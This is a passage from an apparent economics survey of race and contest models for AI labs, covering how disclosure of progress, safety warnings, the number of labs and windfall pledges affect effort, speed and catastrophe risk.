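Averaged over all the news the contestants might hear, this becomes E[c′(a)] = E[g(x)]. The right side is the same whatever the organiser reveals, because in a symmetric equilibrium the news rule does not affect first-stage effort. If costs are quadratic, c(a) = ka²/2, then c′(a) = ka and

E[a] = E[c′(a)]/k = E[g(x)]/k.

Contestants who know who is ahead, and by how much, try harder when the contest is close and less hard when it is lopsided. These two changes cancel out, so average effort is the same with or without the news.

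They do not cancel if marginal cost is curved. For illustration, suppose that a little more effort is worth 9 when the scores are close and 1 when they are far apart, and that both cases are equally likely. Contestants who don't know the score act on the average, 5. The results for three marginal cost curves are:

| Marginal cost | Average effort, score secret | Average effort, score public | Average cost, score secret | Average cost, score public |
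|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² (gets steeper) | 2.2 | 2 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| a (straight) | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 20.5 |
| √a (gets flatter) | 25 | 41 | 83 | 243 |

Aoyagi proves that if marginal cost gets steeper as effort rises, revealing nothing is the best policy for an organiser who wants effort. Publicity raises effort in close contests, but too little to make up for the fall in lopsided ones. If marginal cost gets flatter, the best policy is to reveal everything.

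The cost of that effort, however, is higher in all three rows when the score is public, because contestants then concentrate their effort in close contests, where each extra unit is expensive. The middle row has the same cost curve as Gan's calibration for AI. On these assumptions, better information about the standings would make AI research more expensive without changing its average pace.

Nobody quits in Aoyagi's model, because luck can overturn any lead. The contestants also have nothing to learn about their own ability. Ederer's *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments* adds ability that makes effort more productive. Workers then learn from feedback how productive they are as well as where they stand, and feedback also gives them a reason to work harder before the evaluation to look strong.

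News about what rivals have spent can have a different effect from news about the score. Hinnosaar (2018) studied contests where players choose their effort in turn, and proved that total effort is highest when later players see all earlier efforts and lowest when they see none. For example, three labs in a Tullock contest with r = 1 and a prize of 100 spend 66.7 in total if none can see the others' choices. If each sees what the labs before it committed, they spend 35.9, 26.3 and 16.7, or 78.9 in total. The first lab spends heavily because this makes the later ones cut back, but they cut back by less than it adds. By this logic, publicly announcing data-centre budgets could increase total spending on AI.

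### "It can be done" and "you are behind"

In the models above, everyone knows that the goal is attainable. When nobody is sure of this, a rival's breakthrough encourages others to keep working, because it shows that the problem can be solved, but also discourages them, because it shows that they are behind. Bimpikis and colleagues analyse both effects in a two-stage race whose first stage may be impossible to complete.

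Suppose, ignoring interest, that research costs a lab 10 a year, that the first stage takes an average of one year if it is possible at all, and that the second takes an average of two. A lab that has finished the first stage will continue if the prize is worth at least 20. A lab that is still working on the first stage when it learns that its rival has finished it will continue only if the prize is worth at least 40. The trailing lab will therefore quit on hearing the news if the prize is 30, but stay in the race if the prize is 50, even if it had been about to conclude that the first stage was impossible.

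Hearing no news can also reduce spending, because it makes a lab less confident that the project is possible. Suppose two labs each think there is a 50% chance that the first stage is possible. After a year with no breakthrough of its own and no news of its rival, a lab puts the chance at 12% if it would have heard of any breakthrough by the rival, and at 24% if it would have heard only if the rival had finished the whole project. Full transparency therefore makes both labs give up sooner if neither makes progress. Bimpikis and colleagues compare a contest that announces progress at once with one that announces only the final winner, for the same expected prize budget. They find that announcing only the winner makes it more likely that somebody finishes, but successful projects take longer.

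They find that an organiser can often do better by saying nothing for a set period and then revealing any progress. The AI race has no organiser, so each lab decides what to reveal. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model this choice for two firms. A firm that discloses its first-stage solution earns an immediate reward but lets its rival start on the second stage. If it keeps the solution secret, it can work on the second stage alone, but its rival may solve the first stage too and claim half the reward.

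In the only symmetric equilibrium, firms disclose a first-stage success if it comes early, keep it secret if it comes later, and quit if they have not succeeded by a certain date. Suppose the first stage is worth 60 and the second 40. Just before the quitting date, a firm that has solved the first stage can disclose it and expect 60 plus half of 40, or 80. If it stays silent and its rival has found nothing, the rival will soon leave, and the firm will collect all 100. Long before that date, the rival is likely to stay and may solve the first stage itself, so the firm does better to disclose and take the 60.

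In this model, a late breakthrough therefore neither encourages nor discourages the rival, who never hears of it. Song and Zhao also find that when research is costly and the first stage is probably solvable, a single firm is more likely to finish the project than two competitors, because competitors who fear they have fallen behind quit too early.

### Safety warnings that reveal progress

A lab may also reveal its progress when it warns of a danger. If it publishes proof that its model can break into widely used software, it helps defenders fix the software but also shows rivals that it has built such a model. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses this situation with two labs, A and B.

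Lab A has found verifiable evidence of a hazard and can publish it or stay silent. B knows that the evidence is genuine, but it doesn't know how advanced A's research is. After seeing whether A has published a warning, B either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- b is A's gain from publishing, before the cost of preparing the warning. It includes the harm that A avoids and any outside reward.
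- K_H is A's loss if B accelerates when A is advanced.
- K_L is A's smaller loss if B accelerates when A is not advanced.
- q is the probability that a lab with such evidence is advanced.
- u is how likely B must think it is that A is advanced before accelerating pays. A confirmed hazard raises u, because B would also suffer in an accident.

If q is no greater than u, a warning never makes B accelerate. If q is greater, B accelerates after a warning with probability min(1, b/b†), where

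b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

If q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2, K_L = 1 and b = 1.4, then b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2 = 2.8, and B accelerates after half of all warnings.

B cannot always accelerate after a warning, because an advanced lab would then lose 2 by publishing and gain at most 1.4. Only labs that were not advanced would publish, so B would have no reason to accelerate. B also cannot always keep to its planned pace. All labs would then be equally willing to publish, 60% of warnings would come from advanced labs, and B would gain by accelerating. When B accelerates half the time, an advanced lab publishes if preparing the warning costs less than 0.4, and other labs publish if it costs less than 0.9. If these costs are spread evenly, 40% of warnings come from advanced labs, the share at which B is indifferent between accelerating and keeping to its planned pace.

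A reward for warnings makes both warnings and acceleration more common. If the reward raises b by half, to 2.1, labs publish 50% more warnings, and B accelerates after 75% of them instead of 50%. Advanced labs still publish 40% of the warnings, so an observer who looked only at who was publishing would not notice the extra acceleration.

Ding proves that, without outside rewards, warnings still reduce the risk of an accident that would harm both labs. Preparing a warning and B's response to it both leave A worse off, so A publishes only if the warning prevents more accidents than B's acceleration causes. With a large enough reward, A may publish even when this condition fails. In Ding's example, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and acceleration raises it by 4, so warnings increase the overall risk once B accelerates more than 75% of the time. In the same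 example, a confidential channel to defenders cuts the chance that B accelerates after a public warning from 61% to 8%, because advanced labs can report a hazard without alerting B.

The model assumes that B can still catch up. If it could not, news of A's lead would discourage B, as in the patent race where a small lead ends the competition. Ding cites two other papers from 2026, one by Kocourek and Kováč and one by Shao and colleagues, in which firms announce progress to deter their rivals.

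Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the affected systems. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". On 14 April OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity work.

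The timing fits the model, but the public record cannot establish that Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI's programme had been running since February, and giving defenders wider access is different from speeding up capability research. Anthropic also published benchmark results with its warning, so competitors could learn about the model's abilities from those results instead of inferring them from the hazard. Ding notes that a researcher trying to identify acceleration would have to compare a rival's actions with the computing and release plans it had already made.

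A second episode gives clearer evidence that labs respond to each other's progress. OpenAI reported that within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. But the rumours concerned mathematics, so the episode does not show how a lab responds to a safety warning.

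## What labs know about each other and how much safety they give up

A lab can improve its chance of winning by spending more, or by skipping tests, shortening reviews or moving safety staff to capability work. How much safety it gives up depends partly on what it knows about its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this choice. In the model, a race becomes more dangerous as labs learn more about each other's capabilities and their own.

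### Trading safety for speed

In the model, n labs compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The lab with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A lab gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a lab does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

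Complete safety always lowers a lab's score by one point, so μ measures how much capability varies relative to that loss. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest lab can beat a fully careful rival by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 10, cutting safety seldom changes who wins.

Suppose that no lab knows anyone's capability, including its own. All labs then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one lab cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the cut gains it εes/μ. The cost is that when the lab wins, its system is less likely to work, which loses it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost are equal at

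s = μ/(en).

Now suppose that each lab knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It expects to win with probability (x/μ)^(n−1). A weak lab seldom wins, so it loses little by making its system less safe. Balancing gain and cost as before gives e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is

s = x/(en − e + 1).

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two labs matters. The leader is as careful as it can be without giving the second lab a reason to overtake:

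s = Δ/e.

For example, if e = 0.5 and the gap is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the second lab would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, and winning would then be worth less than 0.3. Losing to the leader is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the second lab does not try to overtake. In all three cases, s cannot exceed 1.

For e = 1 and μ = 2, the disaster risks are:

| What each lab knows | Two labs | Five labs |
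|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

With private information, the better of two labs has an average capability of 1.33 and a safety level of half that, 0.67, which leaves a 33% risk. The best of five has an average capability of 1.67 but a safety level of only a fifth of that, 0.33.

Disclosing labs' capabilities makes some races safer and others more dangerous. If two labs have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8, disclosure lowers the winner's safety from 0.95 to 0.1. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2, it raises the winner's safety from 0.6 to 1. Disclosure increases risk on average in this setting, but with two labs, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, it reduces the risk from 56% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that labs share information only when enmity and μ are both low.

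More labs usually mean more danger, because the top two are closer in capability and each lab, with a smaller chance of winning, has less to lose by cutting safety. The exception is when labs don't know each other's capabilities and those capabilities vary a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two labs to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak labs cut safety and the most capable of five is rarely weak. If the same labs' capabilities were public, adding the three labs would raise the risk from 8% to 19%.

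### Close rivals, distant rivals and luck

The highest score always wins in that model, so it is an all-pay auction in which labs bid by giving up safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They had two states in mind, racing for a dangerous military technology, but the same mathematics applies to two labs. If k is a lab's capability minus its safety, lab i wins with probability

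p_i = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)),

where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their simulation with enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the switch comes at a decisiveness of m = 6, below which public information makes the race safer. Complete ignorance is no more dangerous than private information at any level of decisiveness.

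The switch happens because close rivals raise their safety quickly as luck matters more, which is to say as m falls. If two labs know they are exactly level, a small cut ε in safety raises a lab's chance of winning by mε/4, and winning is worth es more than losing. The lost safety lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, so each lab chooses s = 2/(me). With enmity of 0.9, safety is 0.11 at m = 20, 0.37 at m = 6 and complete at m = 2.2. Under private information, most of the danger comes from weak labs that gamble. A little more luck does not change their position much, so their safety rises slowly as m falls, and at some point private information becomes the more dangerous case.

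Publicity does not always add much danger, even when a race is highly decisive. At the simulation's values, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% in a fully decisive race, whether information is public or private. In a race without luck, publicity is clearly worse only when capabilities vary more widely than they do in the simulation.

At m = 6, a lab that dropped all its precautions against an equally able, fully careful rival would win 99.8% of the time. If a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by about 2.5, as Gan assumes, m would reach 6 only if complete safety delayed a lab by six and a half years. If the delay were one year, m would be about 0.9, and labs would take every precaution even against equally able rivals. But a lab that believed a lead of a few months could decide the race would act as if m were much higher.

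Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its missile production without giving proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Proof of the true numbers might have prevented the build-up. Sputnik's launch, by contrast, showed the United States that a close rival was ahead, and President Eisenhower, who had not made speed a priority, hurried the American satellite programme.

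They also use the atomic bomb to illustrate rising decisiveness. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long a bomb would take. It increased funding drastically and later went ahead with the first test, even though Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

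These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they are weak tests of the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and the missile example shows how many weapons each side built, not how much safety it gave up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that decide whether to use a technology before learning how to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, it finds that a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

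### Knowing the gap but not the leader

Leader uncertainty differs slightly from these cases, because two labs may know roughly how far apart they are but not which is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two states considering a moratorium on superintelligence, leaves uncertainty about the capability gap to future work. But the rule used by Emery-Xu and colleagues is enough to work out a simple case of leader uncertainty.

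Suppose both labs know the size of the gap, and each thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. They then choose the same safety level,

s = 1/(2emp(1 − p)),

where p is the stronger lab's chance of winning if both are equally careful. With m = 6 and enmity of 0.9, the disaster risks are:

| Capability gap | Both know who leads | Neither knows who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 60% |
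| 0.5 | 46% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

When the gap is 0.5 and the labs know who leads, the laggard cuts its safety to 0.29 because it would probably lose otherwise. The leader responds by cutting its own to 0.63. If neither lab knows who leads, neither has reason to be desperate, and a small cut in safety is unlikely to change the result. Hiding who leads matters little when the labs are nearly level, because each then has about the same incentive whether it is ahead or behind.

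This benefit depends on the number of labs staying the same. As the entry models showed, uncertainty about who is ahead can bring in labs that would stay out if they knew they were behind. In the example with e = 1 and μ = 2, two labs whose capabilities are public run a 42% risk of disaster. If nobody knows any capability, the risk is 0% with two labs, 33% with three and 50% with four. Ignorance therefore still lowers the risk in this example if it attracts one extra lab, but raises it if it attracts two.

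### Harm caused by the losing lab

In the model so far, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by giving the winner's safety a weight γ and the loser's a weight 1 − γ, where γ is between 0.5 and 1. If γ is 0.5, the two labs' precautions matter equally.

Both labs then become less careful. A lab that cuts its safety still gets the whole increase in its chance of winning, but its own precautions now determine only part of the risk. When neither lab knows any capability, the change multiplies each lab's safety by

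γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e),

as long as safety was not already at its maximum. With enmity of 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.55. In a fully decisive race with μ = 1.44, safety falls from 0.80 to 0.44 and the disaster risk rises from 20% to 56%. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same direction of change with private information and, in simulations, with public information.

When capabilities are known, the loser's safety tends to be lower because weaker labs give up more safety. Giving the loser's safety more weight therefore raises the risk even before either lab changes its behaviour. A model in which the loser can also do harm is closer to frontier AI than one in which only the winner can, since a lab in second place also runs powerful systems and sells access to them.

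### Agreeing to share the prize before anyone leads

Labs cut safety because winning is worth so much more than losing. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. Under their preliminary schedule, a firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's annual output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above that.

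Such a promise has a low expected cost when a firm is unlikely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a firm that might earn $5 trillion a year from 2060 and would then owe about $488 billion annually. If those profits were certain, the promise would cost the firm $64.9 billion in present value. With a 1% chance of success, the expected cost falls to $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Directors could defend the smaller sum to shareholders more easily, because American courts judge a corporate gift by what the firm expected when it made the promise.

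*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. The pledge takes effect only if every lab signs, so no lab risks being the only one bound by it. A new parameter, d, measures how much the labs dislike donating. At d = 0 they value money they give away as much as money they keep, and at d = 1 they consider giving it away as bad as a disaster.

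If the winner must give away everything, labs have nothing to race for, so they all choose complete safety and each expects a payoff of 1 − d. Labs that don't yet know their positions sign if this exceeds what they expect from the race. For two labs with e = 1 and μ = 2, each expects 0.29 from the race, so they sign if d is at most 0.71.

Once capabilities are public, the main difficulty is getting the leader to agree to a clause. Suppose e = 1, d = 0.4 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. Without a clause, its safety and expected payoff are both 0.3. A pledge of about 80% of the prize is enough to make complete safety its best choice, and raises its payoff to 0.68. But a leader 1.0 ahead would already be completely safe and sure to win, so it would refuse a clause that reduced its payoff below 1.

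The formulas in the windfall paper give these limits for μ = 2:

| Labs and enmity | Highest d at which labs sign early | Average highest d at which the leader signs late | Chance that the leader is already completely safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs, e = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 56% |
| Five labs, e = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 24% |
| Two labs, e = 1 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Five labs, e = 1 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 3% |

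An early agreement is easier when enmity is high, particularly with many labs, because each lab expects little from the race. When enmity is low, a late agreement is easier on average, because labs that know the gap can choose a pledge just large enough to secure complete safety. But this average overstates how easy late agreements are, because it includes a limit of 0.5 for leaders that are already completely safe, even though they would reject any pledge that left them worse off.

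*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* concludes that firms would rarely want to leave an early agreement after learning their positions, but its payoffs suggest that a leader often would if the pledge is for the whole prize. With two labs, e = 0.5 and d = 0.4, both labs gain by signing early, but a leader more than 0.3 ahead would then do better without the clause. The lead is that large 72% of the time. An early agreement may therefore be easier to reach, but it has to bind a lab that later regrets signing. By then, as the paper acknowledges, that lab may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

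### Labs that hold back their strongest models

AI labs can learn something about relative capabilities by testing their own systems and trying their rivals' products. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues defended the case of complete ignorance on the grounds that research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. That still describes a lab's uncertainty about distant goals, but it fits poorly when a lab compares its newest model with a competitor's.

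The assumption of full public information also fits frontier AI poorly, because labs may keep their strongest systems internal. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 interviewees gave a clear view on whether labs would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought labs would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models derived from it. Others expected word to get out anyway through commercial pressure, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

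Official reporting reveals little about labs' internal systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that the public learns what a released system can do around the time of its release, but that it is unclear whether labs assess internal systems the same way. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on internal models. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what they can do.

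Of the three cases, private information is the closest to what frontier labs face, except that labs can infer a minimum for a rival's capability from its released models. A lab knows it is behind if its best internal system is weaker than a rival's product, but a lab whose internal system beats every product on the market doesn't know whether it leads, because its rivals may be holding back something better. Weaker labs therefore know where they stand despite this secrecy, and in these contest models, labs that know they are weak are the most tempted to gamble on safety.

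The models also treat the race as a single choice, made without any agreement between the labs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* analyses another problem that hidden AI models create when labs have agreed to go slowly. It considers two firms that share the risk of a disaster. A firm that secretly breaks the agreement can build a lead before its progress becomes visible, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then speeds up too.

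How long a lag the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. Suppose, for example, that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 20%, that firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as capabilities can. If running ahead of safety research brings disaster at a rate of 11% a year, the threat of a renewed race can hold the firms to the slower pace only if the lag is shorter than about six months. At 15%, the threat can work with a lag of up to three years. Below 10%, it fails however short the lag is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the lag. In a related model of firms that decide when to stop for good, Fudenberg and Koh find that poor monitoring can lead to a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps going in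 the hope that the other will stop.

Whether labs should reveal their internal progress depends on whether they have a safety agreement. Without one, news that two labs are nearly level can lead both to cut safety if the race is decisive. Even a safety warning can lead a rival to speed up, because it reveals the sender's progress. If the labs do have an agreement, openness lets each check that the other is keeping to it, and a lab that expects to be caught quickly has less to gain from cheating.

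## The number of labs and a disaster risk that all share

Uncertainty about who leads tends to bring more labs into a race, so its effect on safety depends partly on how much danger each extra lab adds. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and more labs usually mean more risk. Other theorists assume that any lab can cause a disaster that ruins them all, and they disagree about whether more labs make the race more dangerous. Much of their disagreement comes from differences in how they measure the prize and add up the risk.

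### When the boldest lab sets the risk

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that the race is most dangerous with two labs and becomes safer as more labs join. Each of N labs chooses x, how far to loosen the limits on its technology. A disaster occurs if any lab's x passes an unknown threshold, so the risk depends only on the highest x. If there is no disaster, the labs compete in a Tullock contest in which x takes the place of effort and α is the decisiveness. A lab gets π if it wins, 0 if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster. With π = 0.1, winning is worth a tenth as much to a lab as avoiding disaster.

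A lab that is more careful than its least careful rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. It therefore loosens its limits until it matches that rival. In any equilibrium where labs do not randomize, they all choose the same x.

To see which values of x can last, suppose that one lab raises its x by 1%. Its chance of winning, if everyone survives, goes up by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. Everyone's chance of survival falls by ε per cent, where ε is called the survival elasticity. (If survival falls from 60% to 58.8% as x goes from 100 to 101, ε is 2.) Survival is worth 1 + π/N to the lab, because a disaster would cost it 1 as well as its average winnings of π/N. The lab stays where it is only if the gain does not exceed the loss:

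α(N − 1)π/N² ≤ ε(1 + π/N),

which simplifies to

α(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)) ≤ ε.

For small prizes, the left side falls as N grows. A small advantage is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one, but a disaster harms the lab almost as much as it would with fewer rivals.

Polborn works through a case where the risk of disaster rises in proportion to x. If L is the left side of the condition, the safest equilibrium then has a risk of L/(1 + L). With π = 0.1, this gives the columns headed "small steps" below:

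| Labs | α = 3, small steps | α = 3, any step | α = 30, small steps | α = 30, any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

The condition is necessary but not always sufficient, because it covers only small changes in x. One lab among ten gains little from a small step, but a larger step can put it ahead of all nine rivals. The columns headed "any step" account for these larger steps. Adding labs still makes the race safer in these examples, but by much less when the contest is decisive.

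A single lab would take no risk, since it would win anyway. Two labs in a highly decisive contest run a 42% risk of disaster for a prize worth only a tenth of what either would lose in the disaster.

The lab that most wants to win determines the risk for everyone. If α = 3 and two labs have prizes of 0.1 and 1, the risk is 33%, the same as if both had a prize of 1. There is also always an equilibrium in which every lab is as reckless as possible, because no lab gains by being careful alone. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, which labs would reach if they chose one after another.

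The labs in this model agree on how likely each level of x is to cause a disaster. Polborn's main historical example shows how hard that probability is to know. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, said he would stop if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", since the real question was whether the physicists' model was right. An early hydrogen bomb test yielded two and a half times what its designers had calculated.

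### How large the prize is

Polborn proves that more labs make the race safer only for prizes of at most 1. At a prize of π = 10, the left side of the condition rises from 0.42α with two labs to a peak with four. It is 0.53α with five labs and does not return to its two-lab level until there are twelve.

A lab with a prize of 1 would be indifferent between losing the race safely and tossing a coin between victory and disaster. Polborn regards smaller prizes as the normal case, because almost everyone would refuse that coin toss if disaster meant death. But a company that cares only about profit may accept it, because disaster costs the company only the income it would have earned as a loser, which may be small compared with the winner's profits. As π grows without limit, the left side approaches α(N − 1)/N, which is 0.5α for two labs and 0.8α for five. More rivals always make the race more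 dangerous in that limit.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In Polborn's model, loosening the limits costs nothing and labs never run short of money. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead assume that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and raises the risk that AGI ends in disaster. Polborn is an author of both papers, and their opposite results come from different assumptions.

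A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm's chance of finishing first is its share of all spending on speed. The probability that its system is safe is the share of its budget it spends on safety, and only a safe win is worth anything. Each of N equal firms then spends (N − 1)/(2N − 1) of its budget on speed. That is 33% with two firms, 40% with three and 44% with five, and the risk of disaster is the same percentage. If safety depended on the amount spent instead of the share, splitting the pool among more firms would raise the risk even more, because each firm would also have a smaller budget.

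Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The reason, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a disaster costs every firm 100, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The winner expects 40 − 60 = −20 and a loser expects −60. A firm that believes its rival will build AGI anyway is better off trying to win, although both firms would prefer that nobody built it.

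More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but they lower risk only when the number of firms is below the critical size, and raise it above that size. When there are few firms, extra resources can let each one invest in both safety and speed. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, instead of only taxing or restricting their resources.

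Competition may also make firms deploy too slowly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy AI systems whose safety is uncertain. A first-mover advantage can lead to premature releases, especially if the firms' technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' experience, and then fewer firms enter than would be best for the industry.

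### When every lab adds its own risk

Gan finds that labs race harder when there are more of them, even without assuming a fixed pool of resources. In the baseline, each of N labs causes 1/N of the industry's risk. As N grows, a lab that speeds up adds less to the total risk but still keeps the benefit of being ahead for itself.

The incentive to race in Gan's model contains the same expression as Polborn's condition, (N − 1)π/(N(N + π)). In Polborn's units, Gan's baseline prize is 3, because the winner gains three times what a losing lab would forfeit in a disaster. But since each lab causes only one Nth of the risk, Gan's expression is N times as large. The table shows how the incentive changes with the number of labs, leaving out decisiveness:

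| Labs | Boldest lab sets the risk, π = 0.1 | Boldest lab sets the risk, π = 3 | Boldest lab sets the risk, π = 10 | Each lab causes one Nth of the risk, π = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 2.08 |

Gan also considers labs that each bring a fixed amount of danger, so a fourth lab adds risk without reducing the amount that each of the others contributes. Each lab's incentive to race is then strongest with three labs, and individual labs may slow down as more join. The total risk still rises with every added lab in the cases Gan computes, from one lab to five. Under Polborn's assumption, the total would not rise with every added lab, because a lab that goes no further than the others adds no danger.

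Whether more AI labs mean more danger therefore depends on the kind of disaster. If it would come from the first system beyond some level of capability, the most advanced lab matters most. If it could come from an accident or a theft at any lab, each additional lab adds risk. Both dangers may be real, and a profit-seeking lab is likely to have a prize well above 1, so Polborn's reassuring result is hard to rely on for AI companies.

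### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to go from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power each lab may use for capability research would extend this to 69 months and lower the probability to 6%. The rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff, which excludes the interests of everyone else.

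Slowing down helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. With an extra month, people know more about making each new system safe by the time it arrives, but they are also exposed to dangerous systems for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in risk the value of a month.

A racing lab will wait only if a month of delay is worth much more than the common rule requires. Arriving a month sooner raises the lab's expected payoff by 2.75%. Of this, 0.25 points come from getting the money earlier and 2.5 points from better odds of winning. The lab's own research causes only a third of the total risk, so it slows down only if a month of delay is worth at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under the common rule, no lab can get ahead and the labs count the whole risk, so a month of delay needs to be worth only 0.25%.

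Gan's main cases are:

| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length in months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
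| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The research shares under a common rule are tiny because the total supply of computing power doubles every six months. Cutting a lab's share from 50% to 25% adds only about four months.

Racing labs go faster than the common rule because each wants to win the contest and each ignores the part of the risk that falls on its rivals. How much of the difference Gan attributes to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first, so that speed no longer affects who wins, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs first count the whole risk of their own research, the probability falls to 33%, and then removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. Neither cause alone would make labs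 race at anything like full speed.

### How far the numbers depend on the inputs

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the contest's decisiveness so that three racing labs would match that pace. The model predicts the longer period under a common rule, but that prediction depends on these inputs.

If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the gap between the two shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second, an average of 44%. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is below about 12%, labs would go faster than the assumed speed even without a contest.

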